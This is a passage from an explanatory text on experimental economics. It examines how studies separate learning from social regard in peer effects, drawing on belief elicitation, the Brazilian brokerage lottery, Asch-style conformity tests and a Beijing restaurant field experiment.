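The stated probabilities were flawed, however, because they depended on how the question was worded. Bellemare and colleagues asked some proposers how many people would accept each offer and others how many would reject it. The first group's answers implied lower rates of acceptance, especially for very unequal offers. The wording can't have affected the offers themselves, because the proposers had already made them. Bellemare and colleagues corrected for the difference by assuming that the two wordings biased the answers equally in opposite directions. This is a reasonable guess, but we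 can't tell from the answers alone whether it is right.

### How far beliefs narrow the range

A smaller experiment shows what stated beliefs add to bounds. In *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs*, Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2010) gave 38 senders 6 dollars each to keep or invest. Investing doubled the money and gave it to a responder, who also had 6 dollars and could return up to 18 dollars. If the sender kept her money, the responder could still give her up to 6 dollars. Of the 38 senders, 24 invested.

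A sender may invest because she expects to get enough back, or because she likes the responder to gain or the total to grow. The model represents the second motive as a fixed bonus for investing. Without information about beliefs, the share of senders who invested implies only that the bonus is worth between about −9 and 15 dollars, even if we take as given the study's estimate of how strongly senders respond to money. If we also assume that senders expect to get back at least as much when they invest as when they don't, the upper limit falls to about 9 dollars. Using the senders' stated beliefs gives a single estimate of about 5 dollars, but it is imprecise because there were so few senders.

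Senders who had invested thought on average that there was a 25 percent chance of getting nothing back, compared with 48 percent among those who had kept their money. These beliefs may explain their decisions, or the senders may have adjusted their answers afterwards to justify what they had done. To check, the experimenters asked for the beliefs of observers, who read the same instructions but made no decisions and so had nothing to justify. The observers' beliefs did not differ significantly from the senders'. This is some evidence against such adjustment, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest distortion.

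### Do people act on the beliefs they report?

Solving for λ makes sense only if people base their choices on the beliefs they report. The evidence for this is mixed. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest cite a 2002 study by Nyarko and Schotter, in which players' choices fitted their stated beliefs better than beliefs the researchers inferred from earlier play. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found that players' actions often did not fit their stated beliefs. When they don't fit, an observer who assumes they do will mistake carelessness or confusion for a preference.

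Mismatches may be much rarer when the task is simple. In *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, Foroughifar showed 151 people two boxes, each with a known mix of black and white balls, and asked them to guess which one a coin toss had selected. In one part of the experiment, each person first saw a ball drawn from the selected box. In the other, they saw the guess of a "neighbour", usually an earlier participant who had seen such a ball. A sensible neighbour's guess reveals the ball's colour, so people should have done equally well in both parts. Instead, they chose the less likely box 4.9 percent of the time after seeing a ball, and went against the neighbour's guess 11.2 percent of the time.

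Someone who went against the neighbour's guess may have doubted that it was good evidence, or may have disliked copying, which would mean a negative regard weight. After each guess, Foroughifar asked people how likely they thought it was to be right. In both parts, people chose a box they considered less likely only 1.8 percent of the time. The rest of their mistakes came from beliefs that favoured the wrong box, which occurred 3.1 percent of the time after seeing a ball and 9.5 percent of the time in the social part. According to these reports, people went against their neighbours more because of what they believed than because of a taste for being different.

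The reports alone are not quite conclusive, because a person who has just made a guess out of a dislike of copying may be reluctant to say that it is probably wrong. But another part of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Some people saw both the neighbour's guess and the ball behind it, and their error rate was not significantly higher than when they saw a ball on their own. A dislike of copying should still have affected them, because they could see the neighbour's guess. Replacing the neighbour with a computer that followed a simple, fully explained rule also reduced the error rate, from 14.5 to 9.4 percent.

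### When incentives make reports worse

In most studies, researchers can't check whether people report their beliefs truthfully, because they don't know what those people believe. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling students the probability that the experimenter had selected a red urn, then asking them to report how likely it was that the urn was red. Under the binarized scoring rule, the best report was the probability they had just read.

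Students who saw exactly how each report would affect their chances of winning an 8-dollar prize made false reports 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for a group told only that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning. The gap was larger for probabilities other than 50 percent, at 52.8 versus 20.3 percent. Most of the false reports from students who saw the details were too close to 50 percent.

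The payments help explain why. When the probability of red is 80 percent, an honest report wins 96 percent of the time if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue, or 84 percent overall. Reporting 70 percent instead changes those chances to 91 and 51 percent. This lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and average earnings by 8 cents, but giving up 5 points on red to gain 15 on blue looks like a good exchange. Some students always reported 50 percent, which gave them a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn it was. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5 percent, which was still more than among students who had not seen the payment details.

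An observer could easily mistake this pull towards 50 percent for social regard. Suppose a pure learner hears about her friend's purchase and raises her estimate of the chance of a gain from 50 to 60 percent, which makes buying worth 20 units more to her. If she reports only 55 percent, her stated belief accounts for 10 of those units, and the observer will attribute the other 10 to her wanting to join her friend.

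Danz and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated a well-known experiment on why men choose to compete more often than women. Men may be more confident of winning, or they may have a greater taste for competition. When participants did not see the details of the payments, men reported more overconfident beliefs than women, which helped to explain why men competed more. When participants did see the details, the difference in reported confidence disappeared and no longer helped to explain the choices. Men competed more in both versions, so a researcher with only the second set of reports would probably have given too much weight to taste.

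In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. This is not a reason to stop paying for accuracy, because both groups in the 2022 experiment could win the same prize and only the explanation differed. The simplest remedy is to tell people truthfully that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, and to provide the details only if they ask. Even then, about a fifth of the students' reports were false, although the students only had to repeat a number.

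Researchers agree less about whether paying for accuracy is better than not paying at all. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest cite two that found no significant difference, and Foroughifar found none in a pilot. Payment may matter more when a question requires effort, or when people have a reason to give a false answer.

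### Hedging and questions that change the choice

People may also use a paid report as insurance. The investor loses money if her asset falls, so she may report a lower chance of a gain than she believes, because the scoring rule will then pay her more if the asset falls. Her report would understate how much she learned from her friend and make her regard for him look stronger than it is.

A common remedy is to pay for either the choice or the report, selected at random, so that the participant can't use one payment to offset the other. *M Equilibrium* (2018) describes game experiments that used this method in each round, together with a version of the binarized rule.

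But *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* shows that random payment is not always enough when a question asks for only part of what someone believes. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, and a woman thinks the chances are 50, 45 and 5 percent. She picks a box and then reports how likely she is to be right. A correct pick is worth 10 dollars, the report can win her 30 dollars under the binarized rule, and a coin toss decides which of the two is paid. If she picks the first box and reports 50 percent, she expects 5 dollars from the pick or 22.50 from the report, for an average of 13.75. If she picks the third box and reports 5 percent, she expects 0.50 or about 28.58, for an average of about 14.54. She does better by picking the box she thinks is almost certainly empty, because she can predict more accurately whether that pick is right.

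Asking for the probability that the prize is in the first box would solve this problem, because the payment for her answer would not depend on which box she picked. A smaller payment for the report would also help. Foroughifar asked whether a guess was right, as in this example, but the answers were unpaid, so nobody could profit from guessing badly.

Asking people for their beliefs can change their choices even when the payments are well designed. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* cites a 2009 study by Rutström and Wilcox in which paying for beliefs changed how people played a repeated game, perhaps because it made them think differently about the game. Asking after the choice avoids this, but people may then report beliefs that justify what they did. A researcher can check for both problems by asking one group before they choose, a second group afterwards, and a third group not at all.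 If all three groups choose alike, the questions probably did not affect the choices. If the first two groups also report similar beliefs, people probably did not adjust their beliefs to fit their choices.

### Reports with an audience

Caring about others can distort what people report as well as what they choose. Suppose a pure matcher thinks a share is worth 10 dollars but names 12 to be closer to her friend's 16. If the friend will also hear her report, she may say that 12 is her honest estimate. The observer will then infer that λ is 0 and mistake her for a pure learner. This error is most likely among people who care most about what others think.

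The obvious remedy is to let her report in private, provided she believes it is private. Paying her for accuracy also helps. Suppose she minds her report's distance from her friend's figure as much as her choice's distance from it, with a regard weight of 0.5. If the payment makes errors in her report matter ten times as much to her as errors in her choice, she reports (10 × 10 + 0.5 × 16) / 10.5, or about 10.3. The observer then infers a λ of about 0.43, which is much closer to the truth.

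People may also want to look good to the researcher. An investor who is embarrassed to have followed her friend may exaggerate how good she thought the asset was. Hiding her answer from her friend does not remove this motive unless the researcher can't tell whose answer it is. In the Dutch experiment, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest told participants that the experimenters would not learn their identities.

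### Using an imprecise report

Many people do not have an exact probability or estimate in mind, so Manski suggests letting them report a range. If the investor says the share is worth between 10.50 and 11.50 dollars, and she named 12 when her friend named 16, λ must lie between 0.125 and 0.375.

An observer can treat a doubtful report in the same way. If she reports 11 and he trusts her answer to within 25 cents, λ is between about 0.19 and 0.31. If he trusts it only to within a dollar, λ could be anything from 0 to 0.5. He already knew this range from her choice alone, assuming neither weight was negative, so he learns nothing new from the report about how much she cares.

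## What happens when a peer's choice is separated from what the peer receives?

An experimenter can remove one of the investor's possible reasons for following her friend and see whether she still follows him. A friend who chooses an asset usually ends up owning it, so his choice gives her both evidence about the asset and a fellow owner. If his order fails for a reason unrelated to the asset, his choice is still evidence, but he doesn't own the asset. Bursztyn and colleagues created this situation in their Brazilian experiment.

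### A lottery between choosing and owning

Between January and April 2012, a large brokerage phoned 150 pairs of clients to offer a new asset. The firm knew from past referrals that the two clients in each pair were friends or relatives. The asset combined a managed fund with a low-risk real-estate note. The minimum investment was 2,000 reais, worth over 1,000 US dollars at the time and about half the median client's monthly income. Clients had to use money they had not already invested with the firm.

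The broker first called one randomly chosen member of each pair and did not mention the other member. The broker explained that supply was limited and that a computer would draw a number from 1 to 100 for every client who chose to buy. The purchase went through only if the number was above 50. Clients could not change their minds after the draw, so they had good reason to take the choice seriously.

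Seventy-eight of the first clients chose to buy. The broker phoned the second member of each pair on the same day, and a second random draw determined what he told them about their friend. Some heard nothing, some heard that the friend had chosen to buy but lost the lottery, and some heard that the friend had chosen to buy and won. The broker never told them how much the friend had wanted to invest.

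Chance decided which friends won, so the winners and losers had, on average, equally good reasons for buying. A second client who was only learning from the friend's choice should therefore have responded the same way whether told that the friend had won or lost. Any extra purchases when the friend had won must be due to the friend owning the asset, provided that winning did not also make the asset look better.

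The asset's terms ruled out some other explanations. Clients could buy it only during the call, so they couldn't wait to see how a friend's investment did. They had to hold it for a year and could not resell it, so they couldn't buy it to sell to a friend who had lost, and a friend's later advice about when to sell would have been useless. Only 6 of the 150 second clients had talked to the first client about the asset before their own call, and leaving them out does not affect the results.

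### What the second clients chose

The table covers the 78 second clients whose friends had chosen to buy. The average amounts come from the manuscript and appendix by Bursztyn and colleagues, with people who declined counted as investing nothing.

| What the client heard about the friend | Clients | Chose to buy | Average amount | Chose more than the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 42% | R$885 | 4% |
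| Wanted the asset but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% | R$1,833 | 25% |
| Wanted the asset and got it | 28 | 93% | R$3,518 | 54% |

The learning effect is the difference between the first two purchase rates, or 28.5 percentage points before rounding. The possession effect is the difference between the last two, or 22 points. Gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the news had made no difference (p = 0.043 for learning and p = 0.044 for possession). Together the two effects more than doubled the purchase rate.

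Similar tastes between friends explain little here. Second clients whose friend had declined the asset heard nothing about that choice, and 39 percent of them chose to buy. The share was close to that, at 42 percent, among clients who also heard nothing but whose friend had wanted the asset.

In the formal model, each client gets a private signal s about the asset from the broker's call, with higher values meaning better news. A client who hears nothing about a friend buys if s is at least s₁. News that the friend wanted the asset is favourable evidence, so the client then needs less convincing and buys if s is at least some lower threshold, s₂. If the client also likes owning what the friend owns, the threshold falls again when the friend gets the asset, to s₃. Then

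learning effect = P(s ≥ s₂) − P(s ≥ s₁),

possession effect = P(s ≥ s₃) − P(s ≥ s₂).

So each effect is the share of clients whose signals lie between two thresholds. It depends on both how many clients were already close to buying and how much the news mattered to them.

### Was the first effect really learning?

People who learn from a friend's choice should rely on it more when their own information is poor. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by asking clients to rate their own financial knowledge from 1 to 7. Among those who rated themselves below 4, the purchase rate was 33 percent for clients who heard nothing about a friend and 92 percent for those told that their friend had wanted the asset but lost the lottery. Among clients who rated themselves 4 or higher, the corresponding rates were 46 and 44 percent. Simply liking to make the same choice as a friend would not obviously produce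 this pattern.

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.047), but each of the four rates comes from only about eleven people. Financial knowledge also wasn't randomly assigned, and people who know little about finance may care more about fitting in. With a short test of financial knowledge instead of self-ratings, the learning effect was 39 points for low-scoring clients and 20 for high-scoring ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The gap was considerably wider after adding controls for brokers and client characteristics (p = 0.085).

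In an earlier version of the study, *Understanding Peer Effects in Financial Decisions*, Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2012) compared clients by occupation and found a clearer difference. The news had a large effect on clients outside technical fields such as engineering and finance, and no significant effect on clients in those fields.

Learners should also respond more to a friend who knows about finance. The learning effect was 38 points when the friend claimed to be knowledgeable and 13 when the friend did not. The difference is in the expected direction but far from statistically significant (p = 0.42).

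The brokerage also surveyed clients about their beliefs. Of those who had heard that their friend wanted the asset, 67 percent said the news had improved their opinion of it, and these clients were 31 percentage points more likely to have chosen to buy. But the survey took place eight to ten months after the calls. Clients may have misremembered what they thought at the time, or adjusted their answers to justify their choices.

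Part of the first effect could also come from concern about what others think, because a client might buy to avoid looking timid even to a friend who had lost the lottery. In the survey, 11 percent of those who had heard about their friend said they had worried that other clients would find out what they chose. Dropping these clients from the analysis does not change the results, but others may have been reluctant to admit this worry.

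A friend's bad luck could also create new motives. Some clients might feel guilty about owning what their friend could not have, which would make the effect of learning look smaller and the effect of possession look larger than they are. Others might enjoy getting ahead of their friend, which would have the opposite effect. All 20 clients who answered a question about this said their friend's inability to have the asset was not a significant factor.

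### Was the second effect really about ownership?

The comparison between winners and losers fails if the friend's success also improved the client's opinion of the asset. In the survey, 74 percent of clients whose friends had won said their opinion of the asset had improved, compared with 57 percent of those whose friends had lost. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23), and it shrinks to 6 points after controlling for brokers and client characteristics. But the sample is too small to rule out a real difference.

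Clients who thought better of the asset were 31 percentage points more likely to buy it, so a 17-point difference in the share who thought better of it would account for about 0.17 × 31 = 5 of the 22 points. This estimate assumes that the survey answers are accurate and that the improved opinion caused the full 31-point difference. It also ignores the possibility that a friend's success made people's opinions improve by more, since the survey asked only about the direction of the change.

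Other survey answers make a hidden signal seem less likely. About 97 percent of clients who had heard about their friend believed what the broker told them, and 94 percent of those surveyed thought choices were final. Few clients could therefore have suspected that a losing friend had never wanted to buy, or that a winning friend had confirmed the purchase after winning. All but one of the 47 who answered said the friend's lottery result itself had no effect on their opinion of the asset.

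Bursztyn and colleagues also looked at clients who said that their opinion had not improved. Five of the nine whose friend had lost the lottery chose to buy (56 percent), as did five of the seven whose friend had won (71 percent). This suggests that the friend's possession mattered even without learning, but the groups are too small to support much of a conclusion, and the lottery did not decide who said that their opinion had improved.

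Among clients who bought the asset after hearing that their friend got it, 60 percent said that wanting the same return as their friend was a significant factor, and 44 percent said the same of being able to talk about the asset together. Fear of missing a return that the friend might get mattered to 32 percent. These answers fit social regard, but the questions named the motives instead of letting clients describe their own. The brokerage did not ask these questions of buyers whose friends did not get the asset, so we don't know how many of them would have agreed.

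### How firm are the numbers?

Both estimates are imprecise because each group had only 24 to 28 clients. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 2 to 55 points for learning and 1 to 43 for possession. If one more of the clients whose friends lost had chosen to buy, the estimated possession effect would have been 18 points and no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

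Bursztyn and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the clients between groups 10,000 times and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. The p-values rise to 0.052 for learning and 0.063 for possession, slightly above the usual 0.05 cut-off. In the same test, the p-values for the amounts invested are lower, at 0.012 and 0.011.

The learning effect depends on the choice of comparison group, while the possession effect does not, because it does not use the clients who heard nothing about a friend. The 150 first clients also heard nothing, and 52 percent of them chose to buy. When the researchers use these choices to help estimate the purchase rate without news, that rate rises from 42 to about 55 percent, and the learning effect falls to 16 points and is no longer significant. They prefer the original comparison because first clients got their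 calls earlier in the day and under a slightly different procedure. This seems sensible, but the size of the learning effect remains quite uncertain.

### Why the split is not a universal ratio

Learning accounts for 56 percent of the total effect on purchase rates, and possession accounts for the other 44 percent. Learning accounts for only 36 percent of the effect on the average amount invested (949 of the 2,633 extra reais). The share of the influence due to learning therefore depends on which outcome is measured, even for the same clients and the same asset.

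The 2012 version describes its estimate of the possession effect as roughly a lower bound because purchase rates can't exceed 100 percent. When their friend had lost, 71 percent of clients already chose to buy, so the friend's winning could add at most 29 percentage points. In the logit model introduced earlier, where σ measures how noisy choices are, the purchase rates imply that the friend's choice raised the utility of buying by about 1.2σ and the friend's ownership raised it by another 1.7σ. On this scale, possession accounts for more than half of the total increase.

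The split between possession and learning also depends on the order in which they are measured. The experiment measures the effect of possession only among people who have already learned that their friend wanted the asset. If the friend had instead received the asset as a gift, his owning it would reveal nothing about its quality. Assuming the two gains in utility add up, the logit model predicts that possession alone would then raise the purchase rate from 42 to 80 percent. Learning that the friend would have chosen the asset anyway would add only 13 points more, although nobody's tastes or beliefs were any different.

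But the two gains may not be additive. A client who fears falling behind a friend has more to fear if the friend's asset is likely to do well, and the friend's choice is a reason to think it will. The friend's ownership might therefore matter less to a client who had learned nothing from that choice. Only an experiment with a condition like the gift could test this.

The split between learning from others and caring about them would presumably differ for other people and assets. These clients were close to one another, and Bursztyn and colleagues note that studies of co-workers have found smaller effects on investment decisions. The brokerage had also designed an attractive asset that clients could not get elsewhere, and clients heard the news from brokers instead of from their friends.

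How much people learn from others also depends on how much weight they give to others' evidence. Conlon et al. (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, gave 4,489 people in Britain and the United States their own evidence and a partner's, in random order. Participants responded less to the partner's evidence than to their own. A small learning effect may therefore mean that people underuse what others know, rather than that others' choices reveal little.

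### Would more information stop people following their friends?

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that better information would reduce herding in financial markets, but by less than a model based only on learning would predict, since even well-informed people may want to own what their friends own. They also point out that following a better-informed friend can be good for someone who knows little. Following is harmful when people ignore useful information of their own, as in a cascade.

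The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not test the most important step behind it. The brokerage asked about financial knowledge only in pairs where the second client had heard nothing or had heard that the friend lost. So we know that hearing the friend had lost had little effect on knowledgeable clients, but we do not know whether they would have followed a friend who had won.

Which information to provide also depends on the social motive. Ye (2018), in *Understanding Peer Effects in Educational Decisions*, offered help with college applications to students at three low-income high schools in the Chicago suburbs. Some students saw a classmate's decision just before making their own. Among those who saw nothing, 80.7 percent signed up. Seeing a classmate accept made no difference, but seeing one refuse lowered the rate by 26.9 percentage points. The Brazilian experiment could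 not have detected an effect of refusals, because the brokerage did not want to tell clients that a friend had turned the asset down.

Ye also separated the effect of seeing a classmate's choice from the effect of expecting to attend with that classmate. By changing one word, she told some students that they would attend with people from their current class and others that they would attend with people from other classes. The sign-up rates were the same, so students did not seem to care about attending with the classmate whose decision they saw.

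To distinguish learning from a wish to conform, Ye asked students how much they would pay for the programme and how many classmates they expected to join. Seeing a refusal lowered the share of classmates they expected to join by 11.5 percentage points but did not change how much they would pay. Ye concludes that students learned nothing about the programme's value and were following what they took to be the norm. They did learn about their classmates, but this mattered to them only because they wanted to fit in.

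The conclusion relies heavily on the students' answers about what they would pay. Refusals by academically strong students had the largest effect, lowering sign-ups by 42.4 points, while popular students had no noticeable influence. Ye's explanation is that students look to strong students for the norm in academic matters. But we might expect the same pattern if students were learning about the programme, since strong students are probably better judges of it.

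If Ye is right, describing the programme's benefits would raise sign-ups less than correcting students' beliefs about one another. Most students in the lowest quarter by grades signed up when they hadn't seen anyone else's choice, but only 10 percent of them expected most of their classmates to sign up.

Results from other settings are also mixed. Ye lists studies that found learning but no social utility in decisions about microfinance in India, deworming pills in Kenya, paternity leave in Norway and weather insurance in China. Studies of new farming methods in India and Malawi suggest that social utility may matter too.

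*Peer Effects in Risk Taking* (2012) describes an experiment that varied whether a peer made a choice, whereas the Brazilian experiment varied whether the peer got what he chose. Participants picked between simple lotteries and could make their decision depend on a peer's lottery, which either the peer had chosen or the experimenters had assigned. Participants had complete information about the lotteries, so they could learn nothing from the peer's choice. Even so, peers had almost twice as much influence when they had chosen their lottery as when it had been assigned.

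This raises doubt about the 28.5 points that Bursztyn and colleagues attribute to learning. Some clients may have liked to choose what their friend chose, whether or not the friend got it. The larger effect on less knowledgeable clients suggests that this was not the main reason. But the lottery could not separate this motive from learning, because the friend had made the same choice whether he won or lost.

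## What happens when others' choices carry no information, or nobody is watching?

People may copy a peer to learn from them or because they like making the same choice. An experimenter can separate these motives by showing people a peer's choice that carries no information. Someone who only wants to learn will ignore the choice if they understand this, so people who understand it and still follow must have another reason.

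Suppose the investor knows that her friend picked his figure for the share at random. The informational weight k is then 0, and the formula for the observed weight, 1 − w = (1 − k)/(1 + λ), reduces to

w = λ / (1 + λ).

If she still gives his figure a weight of 1/6, her regard weight λ is 0.2. When he has done his own research, she gives his figure a weight of 1/3. With λ = 0.2, the remaining weight of 2/3 equals (1 − k)/1.2, so k is also 0.2. An observer can now explain why she names 12 when her research points to 10 and her friend says 16. His figure raises her best estimate to 11.2, and her wish to be near him adds the other 0.8.

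The calculation assumes that λ is the same in both conditions. But she might care less about being near a number her friend drew from a hat than about being near one he had thought about. If λ is 0.2 for a random number and 0.5 for a considered one, regard explains her whole weight of 1/3, and she has learned nothing from him.

She must also believe that the random figure is random. If she suspects that her friend knew something, and doesn't care about being near him, her weights of 1/6 and 1/3 both come from learning. The observer would still calculate a λ of 0.2.

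### Following people who know nothing

In most laboratory experiments on herding, the peers have some information. In the standard design, which the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt popularised in 1997, an experimenter secretly picks one of two jars with different mixes of coloured balls. Participants take turns guessing which jar it is, each after seeing one ball from it and hearing the earlier guesses. A correct guess earns money. Cascades form in such experiments, but people tend to follow others only when they have a strong enough financial reason to.

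This design rules out neither explanation, because people who want to match those before them could also produce the cascades. But a strong wish to match others should make people follow too readily, and they seem, if anything, reluctant to follow. They may still have some social regard. Conlon and co-authors found in 2026 that people underrate others' evidence, and such people might follow even less without social regard. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals. A learner in a cascade would do the same, so this isn't a sign of conformity either.

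In *Conformity in the lab*, Goeree and Yariv (2015) changed the design so that earlier guesses carried no information. Participants guessed between a jar with 7 red balls and 3 blue ones and a jar with the reverse, earning a dollar if they were right and 10 cents if they were wrong. The first three participants in each sequence could see only the "history of play", while everyone after them chose between seeing the history and seeing a ball drawn from the jar. The history listed only the guesses of people who had seen the history instead of a ball. Because the first participant's history was empty, none of the listed guesses reflected any evidence about the jar.

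A guess based on a ball is right 70 percent of the time and earns 73 cents on average, while a guess based on the history is right half the time and earns 55 cents. A learner should always take the ball, so anyone who knowingly chooses the history gives up 18 cents on average. Goeree and Yariv also promised participants that nobody would find out which source they had chosen, so worrying about what others think should have had little effect on that choice.

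In a second version, everyone's pay depended on whether the majority guessed correctly. To check whether participants understood the rules, Goeree and Yariv (2014, *Appendix for "Conformity in the Lab"*) had an assistant classify participants' explanations of what they had done.

| | Pay depends on own guess | Pay depends on the majority's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the history | 34% | 51% |
| Followed the others, among those who chose the history | 88% | 59% |
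| Seemed confused about the design | 28% | 33% |
| Thought the history included everyone's guesses | 17% | 5% |
| Chose the history, among those who did not seem confused | 17% | 24% |
| Chose the history in periods 7 to 10, among those who did not seem confused | 12% | 24% |

When pay depended on their own guesses, participants chose the history over the ball a third of the time, and then nearly always followed the others. People who guess alike earn the same, so participants might have done this because they disliked earning more or less than others. But that can't be the only motive, because people chose the history even more often in the second version, where everyone earned the same whatever they guessed.

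But that increase is weak evidence of a taste for conformity. One person's guess rarely decides a majority, so giving up the ball costs her less. The 59 percent who followed the majority is also not far above the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Goeree and Yariv also raised the stakes fivefold, so that choosing the history cost 90 cents when pay depended on one's own guess. Participants still chose it nearly half the time in both versions. If each person valued matching others at a fixed amount, fewer people should have chosen the history at the higher price. Someone who wrongly thought the history was informative would have no such reason to give it up when the stakes rose.

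When participants' pay depended on their own guesses, 17 percent wrongly thought the history would include the guesses of people who had seen a ball. Among participants who did not seem confused, the share of choices in favour of the history was half the overall figure, and it fell further in the later periods. A taste for company would not obviously fade within ten periods, but a habit of looking at what others do might. When pay depended on the majority, however, the share did not fall.

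Goeree and Yariv suspect that their classification exaggerates the confusion, because people may invent a reason for an odd choice afterwards. Even so, 17 percent seems safer than 34 percent as an estimate of how often people knowingly gave up money to see what uninformed peers had done.

People can also overrate their peers even when they understand the rules. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, asked participants to estimate the sum of everyone's private signals so far. If the first person's signal is 3 and the second person's is 5, they should enter 3 and 8. A third person with a signal of 2 should add it to the latest entry and get 10, as 75 percent of participants did in this kind of situation. The rest imitated too much because they overlooked that each entry already included the earlier ones. Someone who added both entries to their own signal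 would get 13. An observer who assumed that everyone's beliefs were correct could mistake this error for a wish to agree.

Crosetto and Filippin (2016) point out that people may imitate a group even when its behaviour has no effect on their own payoffs, because they think that behaviour hints at how to do well. An experimenter who wants to set k to 0 therefore has to make the peers' ignorance obvious, and preferably check that participants have noticed.

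Averages can also hide large differences between people. In a later experiment (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019, *Information choice in a social learning experiment*), participants chose between a private signal and the guesses of earlier participants. They differed in how rationally they chose and in which source they favoured. An average regard weight of 0.2 could likewise come from a few people who care a great deal about their peers and many who don't care at all.

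### Answering without an audience

Others' answers also seem useless in Asch's line task, because anyone can see which line is the right length. The main experiment in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) tested 123 male students, each in a room with a group of confederates, usually seven to nine, who gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. The students went along with the majority in 36.8 percent of their answers on those trials. In a control group of 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, the error rate was 0.7 percent. Among the students who faced a majority, about a quarter never gave a wrong answer, and about a quarter gave one at least eight times.

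But a learner might well have followed the majority too. The control group's error rate implies odds of about 140 to 1 that a student's eyes are right. If the other students' eyes are just as good and their errors are unrelated, two others who agree are much better evidence than his own eyes. Deutsch and Gerard similarly remark that a student with his eyes closed might safely stake his life on a unanimous group. A student who still trusts his own eyes must doubt that the others are independent, honest or looking at the same thing. We don't know how strong these doubts were, so we can't assume that k is 0.

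The control group cannot help distinguish regard for others from learning, because its members had neither an audience nor information from others. One comparison in Asch's results does bear on regard. At one of the three colleges, the confederates were often the student's friends or acquaintances, whom he would have to face again. Concern for their opinion should have been strongest there, yet the error rate was the lowest, at 33.4 percent, compared with 43.0 and 39.3 percent at the other two. The differences were not statistically significant, and they puzzled Asch. Students at the first college had also been encouraged more to think for themselves, which may have offset the pressure from their friends.

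Deutsch and Gerard used partitions to remove the audience, but students could still learn from others' answers. The partitions somewhat reduced the number of wrong answers, and would probably have reduced it further if every student had realised that the answers were anonymous.

Even perfect secrecy would only stop the investor from worrying about what her friend thinks of her. She might still feel she owes him her support. Suppose the weights of 1/6 for a random figure and 1/3 for a researched one came from choices she made in secret, and that she gives his researched figure a weight of 1/2 when he can see her choice.

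Her λ is 0.2 in secret and k is 0.2, so in public 1/2 = 0.8/(1 + λ), which gives λ = 0.6. Her friend's opinion of her accounts for 0.4 of this, and the other 0.2 does not depend on being seen. Without the random figure, an observer who treated everything she did in secret as learning would wrongly put k at 1/3 and calculate that λ is 1/3 in public. To separate all three influences, an experimenter has to vary both the audience and the information.

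Deutsch and Gerard's students made the most errors when they were competing as a group, even though they sat behind partitions. This may be because they cared about the others whether or not anyone was watching.

Deutsch and Gerard also asked some students to write down their own answer, on unsigned sheets they later threw away, before they saw anyone else's. These students gave the majority's answer 1.67 times on average face to face and 1.37 times behind partitions, compared with 7.08 and 5.92 times for students who had written nothing down. Writing down an answer does not change the evidence a learner gets from others, so learning alone does not explain such a large drop, unless writing made the students look at the lines more carefully.

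Deutsch and Gerard attribute the drop in errors to a wish to stick to one's own judgement, which they count as another kind of normative influence. They suspect that the students felt publicly committed to what they had written, even though nobody was going to collect the sheets. Errors fell by less when students wrote instead on an erasable pad that only they would see.

This wish can make people appear to learn less than they do. Suppose a pure learner's research points to 10 dollars, and hearing her friend's figure of 16 moves her best estimate to 12. If she also minds departing from her original figure as much as she minds being wrong, she will name 11. An observer who leaves out this motive will conclude that she gave her friend's figure a weight of 1/6, when its weight in her beliefs was 1/3.

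### Ordering what strangers ordered

A restaurant is a more natural place to study people who know what others chose but have no reason to please them. For *Observational Learning* (2007), Cai, Chen and Fang ran an experiment in October 2006 at nine branches of a Sichuan restaurant chain in Beijing. The menu had about 60 hot dishes, so a diner could easily overlook a good one. A list of popular dishes might therefore increase orders for those dishes just by drawing attention to them.

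The researchers used two kinds of plaque to separate attention from learning. At five branches, randomly chosen tables had a plaque listing the five dishes that had sold best the week before. At the other four branches, the plaque listed five "sample dishes", which were the three best sellers and two others chosen at random, in no particular order and with no mention of popularity. The remaining tables had no plaque. The data cover 12,895 bills from the eight-day experiment and the week before it.

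At tables without a plaque, a top-five dish appeared on about 16.2 percent of bills. The popularity ranking raised this by 2.1 percentage points, or about 13 percent. Adjusting for differences between the tables in the week before brought the increase to 3 points, or almost 18 percent. The published version, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), gives a range of 13 to 20 percent.

The sample plaque raised orders by less than 1 point, which could be due to chance. An effect of that size would not be trivial next to 2.1 points, but when the researchers analysed all nine branches together, the extra effect of the ranking was still about as large, and it was statistically significant. However, the sample plaque may not have been a perfect control for attention. Some diners may have suspected that the restaurant was trying to get rid of the dishes on the plaque, which would have hidden part of the effect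 of drawing attention to them.

Cai and colleagues did not test whether diners liked to order what others had ordered. They assumed this was unimportant because the previous week's customers were strangers who had gone home, which is a good reason to think diners didn't care much about those customers' opinions. But in China, the person who pays usually orders for the whole table, and a host may pick a popular dish so that his guests can't fault his taste. Other diners may enjoy being able to say that they have tried the dish everyone orders.

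The other results fit learning without ruling out these motives. Infrequent customers responded somewhat more to the ranking, as we would expect if they were learning from it, because they know less about the food. But they may also be keener to try what the restaurant is known for. Diners were more satisfied with their meal at tables with the ranking, but not at tables with the sample plaque. This may well be because popular dishes are better, but people who enjoy ordering what others order would also be more satisfied.

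### A partner who is a computer

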